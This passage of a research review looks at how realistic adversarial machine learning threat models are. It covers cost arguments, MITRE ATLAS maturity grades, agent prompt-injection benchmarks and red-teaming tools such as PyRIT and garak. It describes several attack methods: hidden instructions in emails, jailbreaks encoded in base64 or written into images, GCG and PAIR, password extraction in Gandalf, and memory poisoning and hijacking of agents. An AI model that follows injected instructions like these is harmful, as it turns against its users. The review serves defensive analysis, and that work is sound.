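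Two teams' results in one contest are weak evidence of how criminals behave, and the rules rewarded patience. Still, Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) used a similar approach to take third place the following year, in the 2022 contest. They obfuscated the source code of the ten phishing pages they were given so that the pages looked more like harmless ones, and scored 46 of a possible 80 points.

Only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in money, and those three counted only expenses. None measured human effort. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan had already complained in *SpacePhish* (2022) that researchers paid little attention to the actual cost of attacks or defences. Suya, Suri and colleagues later proposed in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2024) that researchers consider an attack's running time when judging its success. That would help, but computing time may be a small part of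 the total cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that the expensive part of using adversarial examples is the engineering, because a criminal needs a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace.

An invented example shows the limits of the argument. Suppose an old trick costs $50 per attempt and works 30% of the time, while a sophisticated attack costs $2,000 and works 90% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying pays about $167 per success with the old trick and about $2,222 with the sophisticated attack, so the old trick is the better choice despite its lower success rate. But suppose the attacker gets only one attempt, perhaps because a failure would alert the target, and success is worth *V* dollars. The expected profit is then 0.3*V* − 50 for the old trick and 0.9*V* − 2,000 for the sophisticated attack, so the sophisticated attack is better when *V*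 is above $3,250.

The cost argument is therefore strong for bulk crime such as spam and phishing, where Apruzzese and colleagues found their evidence, but much weaker for a spy with one valuable target. Costs can also fall once somebody has built and shared a tool, because the next attacker no longer has to pay for the engineering.

Whether an attacker computes gradients may not be the most important difference between academic threat models and real attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient-based attack but also considers the objection that real attackers don't work this way. Its alternative attacker tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats, which is less efficient but otherwise much the same. Limiting attempts or hiding the detector's scores also hinders attackers who guess.

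Apruzzese and colleagues go against the habits of the field by seeing value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Evtimov and colleagues were more wary, because a good score on a fixed test doesn't show how a defence will fare once attackers adapt. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to raise attackers' costs, in which case a weak defence is worth paying for only if it pushes them to a more expensive method. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which also audits recorded attacks, extends the system-level approach to how managers decide whether a risk is acceptable.

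### Attacks that nobody would notice

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the paper's conclusion. Apruzzese ended his conference slides by repeating the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)." On their poster, the researchers called the task a *probatio diabolica* ("devil's proof"), a demand to prove that something never happens. They could say only that they had found no evidence that real attackers compute gradients, and they called for forensic methods that could recognise an adversarial example after an attack.

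How much the lack of evidence means depends on how often someone would notice and report such an attack. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each has a 10% chance of becoming known. The chance of hearing about none of them is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000, so silence would be good evidence that the attacks were rare. If each has only a 1% chance of becoming known, the chance of hearing nothing is 37%, and silence means very little. (These figures are also invented, and they treat the attacks as independent.)

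Interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that many companies were unlikely to detect attacks on their models. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. None monitored their models for these attacks. Some watched for falling accuracy, which might reveal a poisoned model but probably not a small number of successful evasions.

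Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, apparently because most respondents did not know. The researchers had to discard the answers, which carried too little information to analyse.

This ignorance is a problem for the other half of the cost argument, because defenders can prioritise the likeliest threats only if they can estimate how likely each one is. One interview participant, whose company let clients query its models over the internet, judged the risk from adversarial examples to be low, mistakenly believing that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems. Another, at a bank, expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, although a client with ordinary access could try to extract data through normal queries.

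Mink and colleagues group the obstacles into a lack of exposure, an inability to assess risk, and organisations that discouraged action. Employers, clients and degree courses rarely required knowledge of these attacks, so people learned of them from podcasts or by chance. Those who read research papers often found them hard to follow. One participant complained that papers introduced new techniques but rarely covered their feasibility or effect in practice, which is the information people need for triage.

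Even a well-informed engineer might have struggled to act, because separate teams often handled data collection, model building and security, and they barely spoke to each other. Participants frequently assumed that protecting the model was someone else's job. Some wanted ready-made defences in the software they already used but didn't know of any. Others pointed out that a defence that made predictions less accurate would immediately cost their employer money.

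The participants were freelancers, mostly young and male, and 21 interviews can't establish how common any of this was. The study also doesn't show that the missing defences would have been worth the money, but it makes it hard to argue that they were missing because people had weighed the research and rejected it. One participant, who worked on military contracts, reported seeing adversarial attacks "all the time" and having to convince data suppliers that they were real. This participant's clients rarely asked for protection either.

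Later papers have treated the original caveat differently. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) accurately reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computed gradients. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited work by Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks, and used it to argue that most defences against them have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. That may be right for intrusion detection, but the argument depends on the attacks being rare, and so far researchers have shown only that nobody has reported one.

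### Do the conclusions hold for language models and agents?

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers and other predictive models. The phishing detector, Facebook's spam filter and the contests all involved classification. The literature count stopped at 2021. Grosse and colleagues didn't send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with systems like ChatGPT, and Mink and colleagues recruited people with experience of predictive models.

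Prompt injection reduces the effort an attack takes, because an attacker can write the malicious instruction in ordinary English. This simple method may be all the attacker needs, whereas earlier simple methods were crude substitutes for sophisticated ones. Microsoft's red team later reached a similar conclusion about generative AI.

Researchers' methods have moved in the same direction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 37 works on attacking agents, which are language models that can take actions such as browsing or sending messages. Fourteen use automated optimisation to find effective wording, and only six of those need gradients. The survey criticises defenders for still testing mainly against hand-written templates, even though optimised attacks now make up more than a third of the research. Defenders may therefore be assuming attackers who are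 too weak, whereas researchers in the classifier studies assumed attackers who were stronger than the real ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make the same criticism in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that developers had tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection on fixed lists of attack strings or with weak optimisation. The researchers got past such defences with stronger attacks adapted to each one. Evtimov and colleagues had described the same weakness in image classifier defences five years earlier. These results show that the defences can fail, but not whether criminals will bother to use adaptive attacks when a template still works.

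Evtimov returned to the question of realistic attackers in *WASP* (2025), a benchmark that he and four colleagues built for agents that use websites. They objected that earlier tests often gave the attacker unreasonable access, so in theirs the attacker can only plant text where an ordinary user of the site could. Simple human-written instructions still diverted the agents at least partly in up to 86% of cases. But the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which the *WASP* team called "security by incompetence".

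That protection was likely to be temporary, since a more capable agent can also finish more of the attacker's tasks. The design of the test may also have contributed to the low completion rates. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that in one basic task, the agent had to comment on a reported software problem, which it could do without reading the description that contained the attack. The report's default title, "A note from a gentleman thief", also looked suspicious. The revised version makes the agent read the description before it can choose the right comment, and gives the report a less suspicious title.

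*Chasing Shadows* (2025) suggests that such problems are not unusual. It checks 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. These include results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, and conclusions about one model drawn from tests of another. Analysts have long had to ask a version of the second question, which is whether an attack transfers to the product their company uses.

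The advice to defend the whole system has held up better than the advice to expect simple attackers. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a tool that restricts what an agent can do in a web browser. Its developers thought the fixed attacks in the WASP benchmark were too weak to test it, so they assumed an attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out the benchmark's attacks directly on the software development site GitLab, and the tool blocked all 12. The test covers one site and a short list of forbidden actions, but within those limits the result doesn't depend on whether the attacker took control of the agent with gradients, a template or a lucky guess.

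## 2023 to 2026: how MITRE ATLAS admits and grades attacks

ATLAS has catalogued malicious attacks alongside red team exercises and outside research from the start. In September 2025, MITRE began grading each technique by the evidence that anyone had used it. Defenders can now sort attacks much faster, though the grade holds far less information than the case studies behind it.

### What an entry contains

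ATLAS consists mainly of tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations. In MITRE's July 2026 data, one tactic is Initial Access, the aim of getting into an AI system. A technique for achieving it is AI Supply Chain Compromise, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim obtains from elsewhere, such as a dataset, model or piece of software.

This technique has several more specific versions, including Container Registry (AML.T0010.004). A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and a registry stores containers for computers to fetch. An attacker who can write to the registry can replace a container with an altered one of the same name, which automated systems may then fetch.

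Each technique record has a description, dates, a grade and sometimes links to sources. It also lists the "platforms" the technique applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents or ordinary company systems ("Enterprise"). If ATT&CK has an equivalent, the record links to it. Fourteen of the 16 tactics have such a link. The other two, which take up most of the pages in attack papers, are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model.

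MITRE links each mitigation, or countermeasure, to the techniques it might stop. Mitigations for AI Supply Chain Compromise include checking digital signatures and keeping an inventory of a system's AI components, according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records.

A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and assigns each step to a tactic and a technique. In the record of Microsoft's Azure exercise, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the red team first makes its adversarial examples at step five of eight. A typical attack paper starts at about that point, with the attacker already holding the model. Recording the earlier steps helps defenders because a company can often block them with ordinary security.

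### Who can propose an attack

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study, and MITRE decides what to publish. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes new case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red team exercises. A MITRE fact sheet gives much the same two sources for the whole catalogue. Neither document mentions academic research, which MITRE listed as a third source in 2021 and which still supports some entries.

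MITRE's public standard for accepting submissions to ATLAS is vague. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announce a new process that makes it easier to submit material, but they don't say how much evidence a submission needs or how many MITRE rejects.

Large companies have a more direct route through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with corporate members. In 2024 the Center started the Secure AI project to expand ATLAS. Colter and colleagues list 15 partners, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Two years later, Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, ten of them from the original list. Security vendors and banks are prominent on both lists.

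These companies help select from the research literature. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, collected work on membership inference to illustrate a technique already in ATLAS, including a study in which researchers recovered more than 10,000 pieces of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in query costs. Verizon pointed to a user of the social network X who regularly publishes jailbreaks for the newest models. Colter and colleagues don't describe any systematic search of the literature, so whether a paper gets into ATLAS probably depends a good deal on whether someone at a member company has read it.

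MITRE also launched a website in September 2024 where trusted contributors can exchange anonymised reports of incidents in working AI systems. A useful report would cover the attacker, the affected system and how the victim noticed the attack, details that papers can't supply. This kind of sharing is close to what Charles Clancy had hoped for in 2020. Because it is confidential, outsiders can't check the evidence.

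### Trend Micro's container study

The security company Trend Micro contributed case study AML.CS0028, on the container registries described above. Its researchers searched the internet for registries exposed by mistake and reported finding more than 8,000, twice as many as in 2023. About 70% of them let outsiders write as well as read, and the researchers found 1,453 AI models in the registries.

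Trend Micro's researchers observed real, exposed registries, but they only demonstrated the attack. The ATLAS record, copied in PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, lists nine steps, labels the case an "Exercise" and names Trend Micro's own research team. Trend Micro's announcement describes the study as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but it mentions no victim or hostile attacker.

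The growing number of exposed registries means that more owners are making a mistake attackers could exploit. The announcement also treats it as a sign that attackers are increasingly targeting AI infrastructure. Finding out whether attackers are exploiting the mistake would take different evidence, such as altered containers that nobody at the company had put there.

Even so, the survey of registries is more useful for triage than most attack papers because it directly measured whether attackers could reach the models, which is the first condition in the mail gateway example. It is still unknown how many of the 1,453 models were being used for something important, or how many companies would have run an altered container without checking it.

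Trend Micro calls its contribution "rare" because MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. The low number might mean that MITRE is strict or that few people submit case studies, and knowing how many MITRE rejected would settle the question. MITRE grades the Container Registry technique as "demonstrated", which is more careful than Trend Micro's description of its own study.

### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

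MITRE calls the grade a maturity level and defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The table paraphrases the definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE doesn't seem to have published totals for each level, so the last column counts only the first 52 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 data, from AML.T0000 to AML.T0020.

| Level | Evidence | Count in the first 52 |
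|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Somebody has shown that it works in a research or academic setting | 6 |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system | 22 |
| Realized | A hostile attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system | 24 |

The proportions in the full catalogue could be quite different, because these 52 entries are not a random sample. MITRE gave low numbers to its earliest techniques, which attackers have had longer to use. The newer techniques for attacking agents mostly have higher numbers.

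Of the 52 entries, 24 are realized, but seven of those apply only to ordinary company systems. The seven include using stolen passwords, obtaining software tools and buying consumer hardware. Attackers need these things, but they make the total less alarming because a company that defends its network already has to deal with most of them.

Some of the grades seem odd. MITRE grades searching preprint servers for information about a target as demonstrated, but searching journals and conference proceedings only as feasible, even though criminals can clearly do both. This is probably because a case study mentions a preprint and none mentions a journal. So "feasible" can mean either that an attack is difficult outside the laboratory or that nobody has documented an example.

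The grade of a broad technique can also mislead. MITRE grades Manipulate AI Model as realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that grade. Embed Malware means hiding ordinary malicious code in a model file. Changing a model's parameters to alter its behaviour and changing its architecture are both graded only as demonstrated. An analyst who read only the broad technique's grade might conclude that criminals had been caught planting backdoors in parameters. In all nine families of techniques among the 52 entries, the broad technique's grade is at least as high as the highest grade among its sub-techniques.

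ATLAS also grades Evade AI Model as realized. MITRE's description covers both adversarial examples and deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of a person, so one case of deepfake fraud would justify the grade. The grade therefore doesn't show whether real attackers compute gradients, the question Apruzzese raised.

### Frequency, cost and exposure

A single incident is enough for the top grade, so an attack that happened once in 2016 gets the same grade as one that happens every day. The grade can also be too low, because a technique that attackers already use remains "demonstrated" if nobody notices or the victims keep quiet. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners had little idea whether they would notice an attack on their models.

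Frequency and cost matter a lot for what a defender should do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris, shows how much with a simple mathematical model. A company is choosing between a normal model and a robust one, which is trained to resist adversarial examples but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by choosing the robust one. The paper assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input.

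If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, the two models break even at *z* = *pA*. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If an attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same model gives

*z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

With *r* = 10, the company could give up 8.7 points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the figure drops to about 0.1 points, even with the same tenfold cost. A "realized" grade is compatible with all of these numbers, even though they lead to opposite decisions.

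The model leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal amount of computing to train. Their conclusion that most companies shouldn't build one depends heavily on *p* being small, and they chose its values using their own judgement. They suggest checking a random sample of the machine learning model's decisions by hand to estimate a likely upper limit on the share that are attacks.

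The grade also omits the number of exposed systems. The platforms field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to, such as generative AI, but a company still has to work out whether its own chatbot is vulnerable. The 8,000 figure is probably the most useful number in the container registry case study, but the grade "demonstrated" doesn't include it.

### An audit of "real-world" attacks

Raff and colleagues also checked whether attacks described as real-world met that description. They counted an event only if it took place outside academia, in an organisation that didn't want it to happen, and if whoever caused it meant harm. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical.

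They then looked for six problems that would make an attack less of a risk in practice:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
- The defender could largely prevent it with existing methods outside machine learning.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, without a full system around the model.
- Academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice.
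- Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the owner, who acted on it, and nobody had confirmed criminal use.

| Case | What happened | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance, a malware detector | Researchers got malware past it by adding text associated with trusted files | Reported to the vendor |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a service's model for one pair of languages | Academic, with little to gain for a thief |
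| Facial recognition service | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Reported to the owner |
| Face recognition | Researchers wore a hat with a printed pattern | Academic, and the pattern would attract attention |
| Proofpoint | Researchers copied a spam-scoring model | Reported to the vendor, with other filters still working |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check with stolen photos and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | A real crime, largely preventable with other identity checks |
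| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | None of the six problems, but no need for machine learning either |
| Voice identification | Researchers fooled it by playing a sound during speech | Academic, and dependent on a known room |

Six of the eight cases were carried out by researchers or became known through disclosure. The tax fraud is the only one that clearly meets the definition. The dispute between Google and Microsoft might count, but Microsoft denied copying results in the way Google described, and nobody went to court.

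This result undermines reading ATLAS as a list of crimes, but the audit is less representative than it looks. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, which removed Tay, the clearest malicious case in the first version of the catalogue. They wanted to know when companies need robust models, so the exclusion made sense for them, but it makes less sense for judging ATLAS, which covers any attack on an AI system. The version of the paper published in 2025 also has the same eight cases as the 2023 version, so the audit covers little of what followed the arrival of language models and agents.

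(The critics are not hostile outsiders. By 2025 Raff worked at CrowdStrike and Farris at Booz Allen Hamilton, and both companies contribute to ATLAS.)

The audit contains a good argument for cataloguing attacks before criminals use them. The Cylance attack was a rediscovery of an old trick against spam filters, adding harmless words to a message. Researchers had described the trick by 2005, and later work described possible defences. Raff and colleagues remark that better literature might have helped. An engineer designing a malware detector is unlikely to read old papers on spam, but might well look through a catalogue of ways to evade a classifier.

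Leaving a weakness off a list can also be expensive. In the ShadowRay case, which Colter and colleagues describe, unknown attackers broke into systems running Ray, software for spreading AI workloads across many computers. They needed no adversarial machine learning. Part of Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them, and security scans didn't look for this because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. The attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, and the hijacked computing cost almost $1 billion by one estimate.

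Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the cheapest option as companies improve their ordinary security, and governments and banks already face determined attackers. This seems to me a sound case for listing attacks early, provided that the grade stays visible, though it doesn't justify spending money on every technique listed.

### Faster entries and the OpenClaw investigation

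ATLAS has grown quickly since the grades appeared. It had 30 techniques at its launch in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and 66 in September 2025. By May 2026 it had 101, according to the copy of MITRE's data in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). MITRE added about as many techniques in those eight months as in the previous four years.

Much of ATLAS's growth concerns AI agents. The September 2025 release added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them for attacking agents. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. One of the additions is planting false information in an agent's memory to affect later tasks. Zenity knows the subject well, but it benefits when customers see these attacks as important.

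MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and Cunningham and Dotter report that it has produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of a new incident. This is apparently the investigation of OpenClaw that MITRE (2026) published on 9 February. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer with little supervision. The investigation covers four cases:

- On 25 January a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, and obtained passwords and other credentials through them.
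- On 26 January researchers demonstrated a malicious add-on that could run code on a user's machine. They also showed how to make such an add-on look trustworthy, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- On 1 February a researcher reported a flaw that let an attacker take over the computer after one click on a link. It received a CVE number.
- On 3 February the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page with an indirect prompt injection could put an agent under an attacker's lasting control.

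MITRE published its analysis six days after the last of these, whereas the Proofpoint attack took 13 months to get from a conference talk into the 2020 matrix. Speed is valuable when people adopt software this fast, but the report had gaps. It lists mitigations as "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques, including escape from the agent's isolated environment.

Researchers produced all four cases, which undermines the way MITRE suggests using them. The report recommends concentrating on the techniques that appear most often across the cases, and treating maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, adds that the analysis identified techniques that adversaries rely on. But four demonstrations can only show what researchers chose to try. Prompt injection may be common among them because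 it works well, or because security researchers were most interested in it that winter.

The report also describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw but doesn't make clear which seven. At least five of the techniques in its table, including changing an agent's configuration and poisoning its memory, were already in the September 2025 release.

In the July data, MITRE grades the compromise of agent tools as realized and cites a malicious tool that stole users' private data. This is a better starting point than the OpenClaw cases for readers who want to know which agent attacks are already happening.

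Other organisations often don't distinguish attacks from demonstrations when they describe ATLAS. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems". The training company EC-Council refers to 57 "real-world case studies". MITRE's fact sheet is clearer because it mentions demonstrations, but a busy analyst may only see these shorter descriptions.

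### How ATT&CK compares

ATT&CK's evidence rule, which MITRE (2026) still sums up as "grounded in real-world observations", is stricter than ATLAS's. Techniques in ATT&CK have usually met a standard that ATLAS requires only for its top grade.

ATT&CK also records more about its techniques than ATLAS does. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. It also lists 178 attacker groups, 57 campaigns and 703 detection strategies for those networks. MITRE's totals for ATLAS in September 2025 include no groups, campaigns or detection strategies. An analyst can use ATT&CK to look up who uses a technique and how to detect it, both of which were missing from the 2020 matrix.

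Version 20 also expanded ATT&CK's coverage of AI, adding "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them break into Mexican government systems. That campaign is evidence of criminals using AI as a tool rather than attacking an AI system, so not every mention of AI in ATT&CK supports adversarial machine learning.

ATLAS and ATT&CK don't always match. Colter and colleagues promised in 2024 that ATLAS would update whenever ATT&CK did. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into two that month, but the July ATLAS data still has the old tactic and links it to the old ATT&CK number. This is a bigger problem for software that combines the two catalogues than for a reader.

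Even ATT&CK's standard doesn't guarantee that a listed technique is common. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources of statistics from 2022 and 2023, and found that 36% of the techniques then in ATT&CK and 85% of the sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Some of these were probably rare, but others may have been hard to see. Companies that manage security or respond to incidents for clients reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied on automated product data or public information.

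The closest available comparison for ATLAS is the 52 entries counted above. MITRE has graded 28 of them (54%) below "realized", meaning it credits no hostile attacker with ever having used them against an AI system. Cyentia asked only whether anyone had reported a technique within about two years, and many of the realized entries in ATLAS might fail that test too.

Cyentia's sources reported Valid Accounts, the use of real login details, more often than any other technique for getting into a network. ATLAS also lists it, as AML.T0012, and grades it "realized."

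## 2023 to 2026: how in-house red teams choose which attacks to try

A red team that tests a product before release has time to try only a small part of what ATLAS lists. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. But a company's own team knows what the product is for and what data it can reach, which researchers who publish attacks usually don't.

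*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest public account of how one company chooses which attacks to try. It describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which began in 2018 with ordinary software vulnerabilities and evasion attacks on classifiers. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

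### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's team describes every attack or failure under the same headings, which it calls a threat model ontology. The table applies them to an example from the paper, an assistant that summarises emails.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the team imitates, who may be hostile or an ordinary user | A scammer |
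| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps needed to reproduce it | The scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to display a malicious link (indirect prompt injection) |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | Language models struggle to tell instructions from data |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware |

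The red team finds the problems and leaves the product's developers to fix them. The ontology has no separate headings for the attacker's knowledge, access or resources, which threat models normally include. A finding recorded this way shows how an attack does harm, but it may not show what resources an attacker would need or how likely anyone is to try the attack.

Impact is the last heading, but the team starts there when it plans a test. It asks what harm the product could do, then works back to the ways an attacker could cause it. The answer depends on what the system can do and where people use it. For example, some attacks hide a forbidden request in base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. A small model may not be able to read base64, so testing it this way would probably waste time. The same model can also do more damage when summarising patient records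 than when helping somebody write fiction.

This approach rules out many published attacks before anyone has to run them. But it depends on anticipating harms, which Bullwinkel and colleagues admit is often difficult. A team that works back only from harms it has already thought of could easily overlook a paper that reveals a new one.

ATLAS plays a limited part in the process. The team uses ATLAS and ATT&CK mainly as shared labels for the steps of an attack, applying them "whenever possible".

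### Simple attacks first

One of the paper's eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In the team's experience, basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and don't account for the software around the model. They also usually need white-box access, which most commercial systems don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Apruzzese's work as finding that real attackers tend to use simpler techniques, but his evidence came from phishing pages and doesn't support so firm a claim.

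They publish no success rates for the two kinds of method, so outsiders can't check the comparison. The order of testing might also explain part of the result. If a team tries simple attacks first and one of them works, it has little reason to spend days on a gradient-based attack. Its records would then show mostly simple attacks succeeding, even if gradient-based attacks would have worked more often.

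The order still makes sense for most products, since attackers also prefer the easiest method that works. I am less comfortable applying it to a model with published parameters.

### A software flaw and a model flaw

Two of the paper's five case studies show how different the findings can be. In one, the team examined an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, with a well-known type of flaw. An attacker could upload a specially made file and get the server to contact internal systems. A tester could have found this flaw without knowing anything about machine learning. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

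The other case involved a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the instructions appeared as writing in an image. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training. There was no faulty component to replace, and the paper doesn't report a fix.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call the image attack a jailbreak but give it the ATLAS number for prompt injection. They give the number for jailbreaks to another case, about using a model to automate scams. Counting attacks by ATLAS number would put these two cases in different groups.

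A research paper would be much more likely to report the image attack than the FFmpeg flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system for vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the conventional papers reported exploiting an AI component. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise criticizes the practice for focusing on flaws in models and neglecting the systems around them. But papers are a poor guide to what companies do, and Microsoft's team evidently tests both.

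### From research code to testing tools

Red teams rarely rebuild an attack from its paper. They use tools that collect many published attacks and run them against any system the user connects. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code researchers release often needs "significant modification" before it works on other targets.

Microsoft released an early tool of this kind, Counterfit, in May 2021. It began as a set of scripts, each written to attack one model, and grew into a general tool that ran attack algorithms from existing research libraries. Microsoft's red team used it to automate techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and replay them against the company's own services.

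Counterfit didn't support attacks on generative models, so the team built PyRIT, which also started as one-off scripts. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components:

- Datasets hold prompts and templates, including known jailbreaks.
- Converters alter a prompt, for example by translating or encoding it.
- Targets connect the tool to the system under test.
- Scorers judge the responses.
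- Memory stores every exchange.
- Orchestrators combine the other parts into an attack.

PyRIT includes several attacks from the literature, including GCG and PAIR. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes a model comply, while PAIR has one language model repeatedly rewrite a request until a second model complies. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report using PyRIT in more than 100 operations, although Bullwinkel and colleagues count just over 80 operations for the whole team. The larger figure may be a count of products.

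The third tool, garak, comes mainly from researchers at NVIDIA and works more like a vulnerability scanner. Each of its "probes" tests for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts. "Detectors" then check the answers for signs that the attack succeeded. A programmer only has to write a new probe to add a new attack.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so automated repetition makes rare failures much easier to find. Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time (an invented figure) and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries it ten times by hand has an 18% chance of seeing it work, while a tool that tries it 200 times has a 98% chance. An attack that a human tester would have dismissed may therefore be a real problem.

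The tools also affect which attacks red teams try. *BlackIce* (2025) describes a toolkit that bundles several of them. Its makers chose widely adopted open-source tools, then checked how well the collection covered ATLAS and a similar framework from the data company Databricks. Popularity is a reasonable guide to whether software works, but an effective attack with awkward code could be left out of such a collection for a long time.

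### What packaging loses

Packaging an attack preserves its algorithm or prompts and makes it easy to repeat, but tends to lose the tuning to a particular target, which may be much of why the attack worked in the paper.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues' demonstration of PyRIT shows how much tuning can matter. They tested it on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. With GPT-4o writing the prompts, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. But the researchers had written a connection and scorers specifically for Gandalf, told GPT-4o that the chatbot thought it was a wizard, and suggested a way to get the chatbot to disguise the password in its answer. PyRIT's users have to supply this kind of knowledge for their own products.

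Another problem with fixed prompts is that developers can train a model to refuse them. Derczynski and colleagues describe tests that follow a set plan as brittle, with limited coverage. To compensate, garak can also generate new attack strings. Some detectors are just as limited. One looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken" in the answer, so it would miss a harmful answer without them. A clean result could mean that the model is secure, that the prompts are old, or that the detector missed something.

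A tool also can't determine what counts as a failure in a particular product. Derczynski and colleagues say this depends on context, and even the way garak groups its results (by OWASP category, for instance) changes which problems look worst.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that testers spend more time connecting these tools than looking for weaknesses. It proposes an AI agent that assembles the attacks from a plain-language description. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's model Llama Scout, with a success rate of around 85% and 232 findings that the system classed as critical. This saves a lot of labour, but the target was a model, not a finished product. Someone still has to decide which of the 232 findings would matter in a given application, so much of the triage now happens after the test instead of before it.

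### Deadlines, clients and keyword lists

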